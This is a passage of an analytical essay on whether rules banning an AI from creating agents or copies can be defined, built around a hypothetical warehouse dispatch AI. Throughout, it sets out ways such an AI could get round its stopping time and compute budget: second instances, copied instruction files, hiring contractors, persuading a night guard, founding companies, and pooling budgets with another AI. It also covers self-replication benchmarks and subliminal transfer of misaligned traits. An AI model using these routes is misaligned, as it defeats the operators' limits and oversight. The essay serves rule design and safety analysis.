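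By September, according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex delegated when the user asked or when the project's instruction file or a "skill" (a stored set of instructions) called for it. Within about three months, the user's own words had stopped being the only way to authorize a subagent, and a file that somebody may have written long before could do it too. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, users must ask for subagents at most settings, but at the highest, Ultra, ChatGPT may delegate on its own when parallel work would clearly improve speed or quality.

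Programmers who use OpenAI's multi-agent feature choose between such rules by writing a sentence in the model's instructions. One of OpenAI's sample instructions forbids subagents "unless the user explicitly asks for subagents, delegation, or parallel agent work". Another tells the model to use them "when parallel work would materially improve speed or quality". By default, three subagents can be active at once. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the number of levels of subagents or on their total number.

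Claude Code lets Claude start subagents by default. Claude delegates a task when it matches the description of an available subagent, and users can encourage this by writing "use proactively" in the description. Subagents at the deepest permitted level do not get the tool that starts subagents, so they have to do their work themselves. The cap of 20 at once applies only to subagents that Claude starts with this tool. Groups of agents run by other features, such as "agent teams", have their own limits. Anthropic also treats scheduling as a separate permission. Ordinary subagents do not get the tool for scheduling a later wake-up, but members of an agent team keep the tools for creating timed jobs.

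Even a rule this concrete can fail to match what the product does. According to the blog claudefa.st, when Claude Code first let subagents start subagents, in version 2.1.172, Anthropic's documentation still stated in three places that they could not.

These limits are enforceable because the product counts only what its own tool starts as a subagent. For the same reason, they cover little of the warehouse list, applying to the second instance and, depending on the product, to nothing else. The rule about explicit requests also does not separate harmless delegation from a bypass. If an operator types "split the districts between two agents" at 13:00, the rule permits the second instance. Without that request, the rule forbids the same instance, even if it would do the same work and stop at 18:00. If the operator types the request at 17:50, the rule permits the second instance to work all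 night unless somebody also tells it when to stop.

### The price of a total ban

A designer who cannot find a good cut-off could drop "autonomous" and forbid the AI to start any process or subagent. In March, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, called subagents widely supported and listed seven coding products that document them, including Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises using them when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has three or more independent parts. It also recommends having an independent subagent check a change before the programmer commits it, because someone who already knows the code may overlook a fault. A total ban would remove this second check along with the night dispatcher.

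The rule could affect a lot of work. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's usage analysis. That figure covers use with and without subagents, but running tests or a build starts processes in both cases. In September, OpenAI wrote that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. People open many of those sessions themselves, and a clause about what an AI may launch would not cover the ones they open.

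The effect of a ban on launching agents also depends on who does the launching. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in April Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings through a common forum. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. Anthropic published these results about its own model, and they don't show how well a single agent would have done. But one agent working around the clock would need about 33 days to complete 800 hours of work, while nine would need less than four. If people started all nine agents, a total ban on agents launching others would not have slowed the project. It would slow a project in which the first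 agent decides how many helpers the problem needs, as a root agent does in OpenAI's multi-agent feature.

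## What counts as a copy under "create no copies"?

A ban on self-copying restricts an AI much less than a ban on launching anything, because the AI may still start compilers, test runs and helpers of other kinds. The word "copy" is ambiguous here, though it sounds clearer than "agent" or "optimizer" because everyone knows what it means to copy a file. An AI at work has several parts, and one can be copied without the others, so what the clause forbids depends on which part the designer had in mind.

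### Four things the AI could copy

The warehouse AI has weights, the learned numbers of the underlying model, which are stored in a file and don't change while it works. It is also a running instance, one process or conversation in which the model does a job. The instance's instructions are the text that gives it its task, and its memory is any notes it has kept. Its behaviour is what it does when orders come in.

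| What the AI sets up | Does it copy the weights? | Does it start another instance? | Does it copy the instructions or memory? | Does it copy the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Frozen dispatch policy | No | No | No | Only if it sends trucks where the AI would |
| 6. Request to another firm's AI | No | Yes, if that firm uses the same model | Yes, if the request passes on the AI's task | As far as the service does the same work |
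| 7. Second instance | Yes on a new machine, usually no on a provider's | Yes | Yes, if it gets the same text | Yes |
| 8. Note for a later run | No | No, the operators start that run | Yes | Only if the later run follows it |

"Copy no weights" is the easiest rule to check, but it forbids routine maintenance. A nightly backup copies the weights file, and a restart copies the weights from disk into memory. Yet a provider can run many instances from one set of weights in memory, so starting a second instance copies nothing, even if that instance then works all night on an account with no budget. The AI could also comply by changing the last decimal place of one of the file's seven billion numbers. The result would no longer be an exact copy, but nobody would notice a difference in the dispatching. Engineers routinely round all of a model's weights to fit it on cheaper hardware, which changes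 nearly every number but preserves most of the behaviour.

"Run no second instance" stops the overnight instance wherever it runs, but it also stops the harmless one that handles the southern district in the afternoon. It is also unclear which instances count. If the warehouse uses a popular commercial model, thousands of strangers are using instances of the same model at any moment. If the warehouse AI asked another firm's AI to rebook delivery slots, it would start a second instance whenever that firm used the same model, and it may have no way to find out. A different model with the same instructions is not a second instance, though it could do the same overnight scheduling.

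A rule against copying instructions and memory covers that case. OpenClaw, an open-source program popular since early 2026, runs language models as long-lived agents. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes how such an agent starts every session by reading a file about its own personality, values and style. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, puts the files that make one of these agents unique at about 50 kilobytes, compared with roughly a terabyte for the weights of a large model. An agent can therefore copy itself by sending only these files, and the copy can use the same commercial model or switch to another. The post rates this as less dangerous than a model copying its own weights, but likely to happen sooner.

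In the warehouse, the rule also forbids the note in case 8, even if it records only that a customer's gate is closed until noon. The AI could therefore not keep any memory from one run to the next. The rule still does not cover the night dispatcher if the AI writes new instructions for it, because those instructions are not copied from anything.

Only a ban on copying behaviour would cover the altered file, the different model and the fresh instructions. But such a ban needs a way to measure how alike two systems' behaviour is. If the AI and a commercial routing program both find the cheapest order for a truck's ten stops, they behave the same way on that task, so buying the program would count as copying. No method can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so the designer would have to choose test cases and a pass mark. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 post about identity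 in AI systems, argues that human concepts such as self and agent often fit these systems badly, and "copy of itself" depends on those concepts.

### Published bans on self-copying

The best-known published ban is meant to cover altered copies. Under the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an AI system should not "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and help. This applies to exact copies and to "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Twenty-four experts signed the statement in March 2024 at a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, they included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

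This wording covers the altered file, since a model with one changed number has similar abilities. It also permits the second instance at 13:00 if the operators approve it and help set it up. But for anything other than an exact copy, the test is how capable the new system is, which has little to do with whether it is a bypass. The frozen dispatch policy can do far less than the AI that trained it, so the ban permits it even where it would be a bypass. The ban also doesn't cover the other firm's AI, which may be much more capable than the warehouse AI, because the warehouse AI did not create it. Nor does it cover a different model that takes over the AI's instructions, because that model is not a new system.

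The words "be able to" also make the ban broader. On their plain meaning, a system crosses the line by having the ability, even if it never uses it. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a report on the meeting, describes the proposal as a prohibition on developing systems that can autonomously replicate. Yet the ability depends partly on where people put a system. An AI can copy its weights if it can run commands on the machine that stores them, but not if it runs behind a provider's interface, where it has no access to them.

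The Beijing statement says developers should show convincingly that their systems will not cross its red lines. A follow-up, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, calls for frontier developers to demonstrate this to the authorities in their own countries. For the rule against copying, they would need a test based on a definition of a copy that somebody can check.

### What replication tests count as a copy

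Researchers who test whether AI systems can replicate have had to define what counts as a copy. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, say a system replicates if it autonomously creates a running, separate copy with the same functionality on a device it can access. A backup on a disk does not count because it isn't running. Installing a different open model does not count either, because that model would lack the original system's functions, including the ability to replicate further. The copy must also keep running if the original stops.

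Because of this last condition, Pan and colleagues mainly tested models with downloadable weights. If a system's model runs only on the developer's servers, any copy depends on those servers too, and the developer can switch off the original and the copy together. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a similar definition, in which the agent puts its weights, application code and runtime environment onto other machines without human supervision. However, one of its test scenarios gives the agent the ordinary job of balancing the load on a model service, where an operator might well want extra copies at busy times.

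Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves, including some with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Over ten trials per system, the success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The systems were instructed to replicate in a test environment, so these figures measure ability and do not show how often a system would replicate unasked.

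In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a benchmark that tests four abilities involved in replication: obtaining the weights, getting a copy running on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping the copy running out of human control. The best of seven models had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 families of tasks, and on the hardest versions of nine. AISI concludes that a model that fails these tests probably cannot replicate in the wild, but a model that passes them all might still fail to combine the abilities.

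These 2025 results are already out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models can complete the whole process against simple targets, and that frontier models succeed much more often. It adds that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware, which would limit where a copy could run.

All of these tests concern escape from human control, but the warehouse AI can get around its stopping time without escaping. If it starts a second instance at its usual provider at 17:50, under an account with no stopping time, that instance works all night. The instance is not a replica as Pan and colleagues define one, because the provider can still switch it off. A clause that used their definition would therefore permit the second instance, whether it was harmless or harmful.

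### Updates, fine-tuned versions and successors

An AI that overwrites its own weights makes no copy, because there is still only one agent afterwards. A satisficer that rewrites itself as a maximiser, like Sally before the coin toss, would comply with "create no copies" while discarding the limit that made it look safe. The Beijing statement avoids this gap by banning self-improvement as well as copying, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* avoids it by restricting self-modification.

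But someone then has to say how much change makes a new agent. A small correction to the weights is an update, a longer round of training on new examples gives a fine-tuned version, and a model trained from scratch to do the old model's job is a successor. These differ in degree. Suppose a version counts as new when its weights differ by more than 1% from the version before. If the AI adjusts itself by 0.5% every night, every update is allowed, and after 200 nights the changes may add up to 100%. If each version is instead compared with the original, and the changes all go the same way, the first two updates are allowed and the third is not, although all three are the same size.

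The size of the change is also a poor guide to its effect. A common way to fine-tune a model, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. For a block of weights W₀ the result is

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are two narrow tables of new numbers, r is their width (the "rank") and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With r = 8, B and A hold 16,000 together, or 1.6% as many. The AI could leave its weights file untouched, add an adapter of this size and act quite differently.

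*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a theoretical reason why no natural line separates an agent changing itself from an agent building something else. An agent in the real world is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it, so both are the same sort of action. The paper therefore treats an agent that learns over time, one that improves itself and one that builds a powerful tool as facing the same problem of making sure that something more intelligent keeps serving the original goals. The boundary is just as unclear with two copies that exist side by side. An agent may think that it controls the actions of both copies or only its own, depending on where it draws the line around "yourself".

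### Traits that pass through training data

A successor can also take on some of its predecessor's traits without receiving its weights, instructions or notes. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. A language model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a second model on the rest. The second model then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

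Whether the effect appears depends on the model, the training method and the system prompt, the standing text at the start of a conversation. As Nief, Fu and colleagues explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model. Nief and colleagues got it for several more by changing the rank of the adapter, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. In one test, a student trained and questioned under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, against 8.9% before training. Questioned with an empty prompt, the same student named them in only 12.9%.

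In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait persists through successive models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had each write number sequences, trained a fresh copy of the original model on each one's numbers, and repeated the step ten times. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The researchers picked two of the three starting models because they produced many usable sequences, so the rates describe only these chains.

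With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. This is a problem for a ban on copying behaviour, because a test under one prompt could miss a resemblance that another would reveal.

Researchers disagree on how closely related the teacher and student models must be for transfer to occur. Cloud and colleagues found that the two had to share a base model or behave very similarly. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must start from the same initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested this on small models whose starting weights, training data and size they could vary separately. They found some transfer under every condition. Contrary to Nief and colleagues,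 they also found transfer when they trained all the weights.

The transfer was much weaker between unrelated models. When the teacher and student were the same model from the Pythia family, 97% of students favoured the animal more strongly than any comparison student did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and order of training data, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. In a second set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, and a model with 160 million parameters passed its preference on to larger models of up to 2.8 billion.

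*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, as well as the teacher's own trait.

This means that nobody enforcing a clause can confirm that a successor has inherited nothing by reading its training data. Most of the experiments concern harmless preferences for animals, colours or trees, but Cloud and colleagues also found that a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, could pass this tendency on through filtered number sequences. Such a general tendency is different from a specific goal such as on-time delivery. The effect is unlikely to matter for the dispatch policy, which is a different kind of model from the AI that trains it. The AI could instead train a policy to dispatch as it does by using its own dispatch decisions as training data.

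### Does a perfect copy inherit safety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that are neutral about when they are shut down, meaning that they will not sacrifice anything to make an early shutdown less likely. Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that such agents always build subagents with the same neutrality. But an agent can easily make a perfect copy of itself by copying a long list of numbers, and the copy will be as neutral as the original. An altered copy that keeps the abilities but loses the neutrality is hard to make. It would probably take training, and the agent would then have difficulty itself in getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for this one kind of misbehaviour more easily than for every way of resisting shutdown.

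If this is right, a ban on copying targets the wrong thing, because only altered copies are dangerous. The argument works for a restriction carried in the weights, as Thornley's neutrality would be, because an exact copy would inherit it. But it doesn't work for the warehouse limits, because the operators enforce the 1,000 processor-hours and the 18:00 stop from outside, through the AI's account. An exact copy running on another account would have neither limit.

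Copying the instructions as well helps only partly. If they include "stop at 18:00", every copy that follows them stops at 18:00. But if they include "use at most 1,000 processor-hours a day", ten copies that follow them can use 10,000 in total, because the limit applies to each copy separately.

Even a restriction in the weights may depend on the other inputs a copy receives. The wolf and owl results show learned behaviour that appears under one system prompt and nearly vanishes under another. Those traits were faint and came from indirect training, and deliberate safety training may well be more reliable. Still, the results are a reason to test a safe agent under unfamiliar instructions before treating all its copies as safe.

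In the owl experiments, Vo and colleagues needed only 90 short examples to make a model mention owls in every answer, so giving a copy a simple new behavior takes little training data. Keeping its other abilities intact was less predictable. Eight models trained identically except for the random seed all mentioned owls every time. But when asked to continue a sequence using numbers only, some complied in 96.5% of their answers and others in as few as 1.5%. This gives some support to Thornley's view that an agent cannot easily get the altered copy it wants, at least with a training method this crude.

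However, an agent that wants help without its own restrictions may not need to copy or train anything. It can send its task to a model that another company has already trained (case 6). Sending instructions to the second model does not transfer the neutrality trained into the first model's weights. Thornley adds that neutral agents would not use resources to hide the subagents they create, so people would probably notice them. But a request to an outside service takes no effort to hide, because it usually looks like an ordinary request to rebook a delivery slot.

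## Do organisations and recruited people fall under the ban?

On its ordinary wording, a ban on creating agents does not cover a person the AI hires, because that person already existed. It may cover a company the AI founds, but only if a company is an agent, and philosophers disagree about that. If the designer stretches "create" to include recruiting, the ban forbids most of the warehouse AI's daily work, which is telling people where to drive.

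### What "create" means in the doubtful cases

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asked whether a corporation is a subagent. He asked the same about an employee, a "seduced human", a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate, and a virulent meme (an idea that spreads from person to person). He left these questions open. Any of these things could carry on the warehouse AI's work after 18:00, but it is often unclear whether the AI would have created an agent.

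Suppose that at 17:50 the AI hires a contractor to read new orders overnight and assign trucks to them. This is a bypass, and the contractor is clearly an agent. But the AI has created only a job and a page of instructions. Adding the legal phrase "directly or indirectly" to the ban would not help, because the AI hasn't created the contractor even indirectly.

An AI can win a person over without employing them. It might chat with a night guard for weeks, until the guard cares whether parcels arrive on time and starts phoning drivers at midnight. The AI has then given an existing person a new motive. If that counts as creating an agent, then a successful advertisement creates agents too.

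A clause that forbids creating an agent needs to identify the act of creation, which is hard when the agent's code is spread across several programs. The demand forecaster, the stock-reordering job and the route solver may each have run separately for months. At 15:00 the AI lets the forecast set the reordering threshold and sends each purchase to the solver as a pickup, so the three programs now manage stock and trucks together. If the combination is an agent, the AI created it by connecting existing parts. If those parts exchange only one message a week, the agent has no particular starting moment.

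When the AI spreads a meme, it creates a sentence, which is not an agent, and it may never deal with most of the people involved. It tells one driver that whoever clears the evening orders will get the best routes next month. The driver tells the others, and by 20:00 half of them are collecting parcels on their own initiative.

A corporation is a harder case, because registering one does create a new legal entity, which can own trucks and sign contracts. The ban covers that entity only if it is an agent.

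### Is a company an agent?

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some organised groups are agents over and above their members, a theory he developed with Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011). On List's definition, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and it can act on the two together. A haulage firm seems to qualify, because its records show which trucks are free, its budget sets a profit target, and it bids for contracts that would help it reach that target.

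The obvious objection is that this is a figure of speech. To say that a haulier wants more night work may be shorthand for saying that its managers want it. List replies with an argument from explanation:

1. Social scientists cannot make sense of how some organised groups behave without treating them as agents.
2. If explaining a thing's behaviour requires ascribing some property to it, that is a provisional reason to think that it really has the property.
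3. So there is a provisional reason to think that these groups really are agents.

List supports the first step by noting that economists model firms as rational actors and theorists of international relations do the same with states. He thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. The second step follows ordinary scientific practice, in which people accept gravity because they cannot explain the motion of bodies without it.

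List also cites formal results showing that a group cannot, in general, keep its views consistent if it settles each question only by what its members think about that question. In extreme cases, the group ends up with a view that none of its members holds. For example, a haulage company with three directors might have a rule that it accepts a night job if a truck is free, the driver is rested and the road is open. The directors vote on each condition separately.

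| | Truck free? | Driver rested? | Road open? | Would accept the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The company | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, under its rule |

The company takes a job that every director would have turned down, so "the haulier thinks the job is acceptable" can't be shorthand for what the directors think. A sceptic can still reply that the three votes and the rule explain everything that happened, without a further agent. This reply works well for a firm with three directors. In a firm with thousands of employees, nobody could trace all the votes and habits, so treating the firm as an agent may be the only practical way to predict it. But that could show only that people lack the time for a fuller explanation.

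The clause gives odd results even on List's view. If the AI founds a company whose only member is a self-employed driver, the driver's own aims explain everything the company does, so there is no group agent and the clause permits it. If the AI founds a company with three directors and a voting rule, it may have created an agent. Either company could take over the scheduling at night, but the clause may forbid only the second, even if all that company ever did was sweep the yard before 18:00.

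If an AI signs a standing contract with an existing haulier, and the haulier is a group agent, it was one before the AI signed. The contract might create a new group agent if it set up, say, a joint committee with its own budget and delivery targets. An ordinary contract would not, because List holds that cooperation alone is not enough. Workers who strike or villagers who build something together remain separate agents with a common project.

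It is also unclear who creates a group agent. List remarks in a footnote that group agents "coalesce out of" human agents, whereas people typically design AI systems and put them into operation. On this account, the warehouse AI cannot make a group agent merely by filing a registration form. The directors make one later, once they have settled on how to make decisions together, and by then the operators may have replaced the AI.

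A designer might try to avoid these problems by writing "create no other AI systems" in place of "agents". On List's view, this would still cover companies, because he regards group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic "hardware". Few designers would mean that, but one who wanted to exclude companies would have to say so.

### If hiring doesn't count

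If "create" has its ordinary meaning, which doesn't include recruiting, the restricted AI may recruit any existing person, firm or AI system. Instead of training or programming a night dispatcher, for example, it can find one who already knows the job.

AI systems have already hired people, although most of the well-documented cases are experiments by one company, Andon Labs, which puts AI agents in charge of real businesses. *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how the company told its office AI, Bengt, to get a gym assembled. Bengt had a computer, a phone and a camera but no body, so it found a worker online. It gave the worker instructions by phone, watched the work through the camera, paid ten times the minimum wage and left a good review. It did not tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching, which Andon Labs calls a mistake. The worker had guessed that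 the caller was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", and had no complaints.

As far as the account shows, Bengt's hire was not a bypass. Bengt hired someone to do what Bengt physically could not, and nobody had told Bengt to leave the gym alone. The same would be true if the warehouse AI paid someone to mend a loading door at 15:00. But the AI could follow the same steps, from search to payment, to hire a dispatcher for the night.

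Andon Labs has since had AI agents hire staff for a shop and a café. An employee of the company told Euronews (2026) that Mona, the agent behind its Stockholm café, had "figured out that someone needed to make the coffee", advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn and interviewed applicants by phone. In San Francisco, an agent named Luna hired the staff of a shop called Andon Market. The news site Blooloop reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the premises and let Luna decide the products, prices and opening hours. Most of these details come from Andon Labs, which has an interest in striking demonstrations. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* offers a partial check, since its reporters spoke to one of three employees Luna had hired, who confirmed that Luna had later dismissed a colleague.

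The shop also shows why a designer cannot close the gap just by adding "employ no one". Luna advertised the jobs and chose the two full-time workers, but according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, they are formally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and legal protections. A restricted AI could therefore obey "employ no one" and still staff a shop.

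An AI without a company like Andon Labs behind it could hire people through a public marketplace. RentAHuman, which opened in February, advertises itself as a place where AI agents hire people for physical work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers the listings visible there on 31 May, along with one from a smaller competitor. Of the 779 that advertised a task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or a bot, and 676 were labelled "human". So about 9% of the task listings may have come from AI systems.

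This is weak evidence of hiring. Users or the platforms supply the labels, which don't show who designed or supervised a task. The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names. YeckehZaare counted advertisements, not finished jobs, and 404 of the 779 were already cancelled. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter tried to find work on the site in its first weeks and earned nothing. At most, the figures suggest that some AI systems now advertise for human help, probably in small numbers. A clause that bans only creation would permit all 72 listings, whatever the tasks were for.

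### If hiring counts

The designer could instead count recruiting an agent as creating one. A commenter on Armstrong's post offered a justification, writing that "agent" and "actor" are "roles, not identities". The contractor existed before 17:50, but the warehouse had no night dispatcher until the AI gave someone that role. People use "agent" this way when they speak of a travel agent or an estate agent.

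On this reading the ban covers the contractor, the haulier and the night guard, and also any colleague the AI asks for help. If a server freezes at 11:00 and the AI asks a technician to restart it, the AI has broken the rule, because an existing agent has taken on a task for the AI's goal. The AI breaks the rule again whenever it asks a customer to confirm an address or a supplier to send boxes. Even publishing a schedule breaks the rule, because the AI is asking twelve drivers to go where it has decided, although the warehouse bought the AI to do this.

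So the designer needs a test that separates the night dispatcher from the technician, and the plausible ones all fail in both directions.

A rule based on payment would forbid the AI to pay someone to mend the loading door but permit the bypass involving the night guard, whom it doesn't pay. Such a rule seems natural because the AI pays the contractor and not the technician.

Another test is whether the person already works for the warehouse. An exemption for existing staff covers the technician and the drivers, but not a plumber called in from outside. It also lets the AI ask an employee on the evening shift, at 17:50, to read incoming orders and assign trucks until morning.

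The designer might apply the ban according to how much a recruited person decides, but this test could forbid both too much and too little. It would cover a contractor told to "keep deliveries moving", who has to plan, and exempt a driver with a fixed route, who supplies mainly time and a truck. But it would also cover a tax adviser who answers a question at 11:00, because that takes planning too, even though it is harmless. And the AI could leave the drivers a simple rule for the night, such as "every hour, take the order at the top of the board", so that deliveries would continue until morning without any of them needing to plan.

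A commenter on Armstrong's post thought it would be easier to ban the creation of other superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, than to ban all subagents. Armstrong asked how anyone would do it. This narrower ban would not cover recruited people, because no contractor, driver or technician is a superintelligence. But it would probably also permit all ten warehouse cases, including every bypass among them. It would not help a designer who wants the scheduling to end at 18:00, though it would suit one who fears only something much more powerful than the restricted AI.

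### Agents that are already running

The same choice arises when the recruit is another AI system, but the way the software runs adds a complication. When the warehouse AI asks another firm's AI to rebook a delivery slot (case 6), that firm may run one long-lived agent for all its customers, in which case the request recruits an existing agent. Or its software may start a new conversation with a model for each request, in which case the request creates a new instance. The warehouse AI sends the same message either way, usually without knowing which happens. A ban on creating agents but not on recruiting them would therefore permit the message to one firm and forbid it to another.

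Two AI systems can also get around their limits without either working for the other. A sister depot might have its own scheduling AI, which runs from 18:00 to 06:00 under a budget of 1,000 processor-hours. The two AIs could agree that each will handle the other's orders while the other is switched off. Scheduling for both sites would then run around the clock, although no one had created an agent and both AIs kept to their own hours. They could also share their budgets. On a day when the warehouse needs 1,400 processor-hours and the depot needs 500, the warehouse AI could pass on 400 processor-hours of work. The AIs would then use 1,000 and 900 processor-hours, both within their limits.

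Whether this is a bypass depends on the operators' reasons for the limits, as with the stock-reordering job. The exchange is harmless if they wanted to keep total computing under 2,000 hours, but not if they wanted no scheduling at the warehouse while its staff were away. A ban that includes recruiting would stop the agreement, but it would also stop the depot's AI from forwarding an order that a customer had sent to the wrong address.

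Such cooperation can arise among agents that people meant to keep apart. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that agents in separate sandboxes came to coordinate their efforts over several days during a hacking incident in July (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

A ban on creating agents gives an overseer very little to enforce when every participant is already running. No participant has to start another, and the first message between two of them may look like an ordinary exchange of information. It is also unclear whether the group counts as a new agent. On List's account, agents that merely act together, like workers on strike, are not a group agent. They would become one only if they were organised so that no one could explain the group's behaviour without treating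 it as having goals of its own. The two depots' AIs are far from meeting that condition, yet they need only one agreement to keep the trucks moving all night.

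## Can a formal definition of agency decide the unclear cases?

Formal definitions of agency settle a few of the ten cases, but the results depend on choices made by whoever applies the definition, and they do not match the division between bypasses and other cases. Since 2018 researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed ways to calculate whether a system is an agent or how strongly it pursues a goal. A designer could replace the word "agent" in the clause with one of these calculations.

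### Does a goal predict the behaviour better?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people predict some things from physics and others from what those things seem to want. Newton's laws give the path of a falling stone, while "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. For an animal looking for food, what it wants is usually the better guide. Dennett called predicting things from what they seem to want the intentional stance.

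Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. An observer describes a system in two ways. A device description is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly take the best action for it, with some rate of mistakes. The observer gathers many descriptions of both kinds, gives each a starting weight, and works out how probable the observed behaviour is under each collection. Call these probabilities G for the agent descriptions and D for the device descriptions. If the observer starts with even odds, then

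P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D).

Suppose an observer watches an unknown program assign each of ten orders to one of two trucks, and it picks the nearer truck every time. The goal "drive as few miles as possible", with a 10% rate of mistakes, gives this behaviour a probability of G = 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the observer's only device description is a coin toss, D = 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the program is an agent with probability 0.997. Then the observer thinks of another rule, "truck A for northern addresses, truck B for southern ones", which fits the ten orders equally well. With that rule as the device description, D is also about 0.35, and the probability that the program is an agent falls to 0.5, although the program has not changed.

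Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The method still classed it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classed the triangle as a device when it ran in circles, and gave it an 8% probability of being an agent after 100 random moves. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the method classed it as an agent with near certainty if the agent descriptions allowed a change of goal. Otherwise, the device descriptions fitted much better.

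Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" between agent and non-agent, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. In one version of their method, a description that takes ℓ bits to write gets the weight 2^−ℓ. If both descriptions predict the thermostat's behavior perfectly and each takes 20 bits, the thermostat is an agent with probability one half. That probability falls to 11% if the observer's language can express the heating rule in 17 bits while the goal still takes 20, and rises to 89% if the lengths are reversed. The stock-reordering job is similarly unclear, since "below 20 boxes, order 50" is about as simple as "keep boxes in stock".

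Orseau and colleagues accept this. They call the probability subjective and say that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. They also had to adjust the weights by hand in one version. If the weights count computing time, they penalise a device description for any planning it does but don't penalise an agent description for planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest counting the length of the goal twice to correct this. For a system whose behaviour one 10-bit goal explains, that cuts G by a factor of 1,024, and a 99% probability of agency becomes about 9%. This may be acceptable for a scientist who states the weights along with the result. But a rule against creating new agents needs a single verdict, and the AI that has to obey it is also an observer with its own weights.

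The method gives a firm answer for some trained policies. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play at a high level by reacting to the board without any search. A list of its weights would be enormous, while "it wants to win at Go" is short, so the method counts the network as an agent. By the same reasoning, a large dispatch network that sends trucks well is an agent even though its weights are frozen, while a five-line dispatch table is probably a device.

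### Would it act differently in a different world?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method looks only at what a system does, so it can mistake luck for purpose. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. A firm, by contrast, would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to them. The paper also points out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that attributing a goal to it could not make the description shorter.

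On their definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) once those actions began to have different effects. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right wins the cheese with probability

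0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

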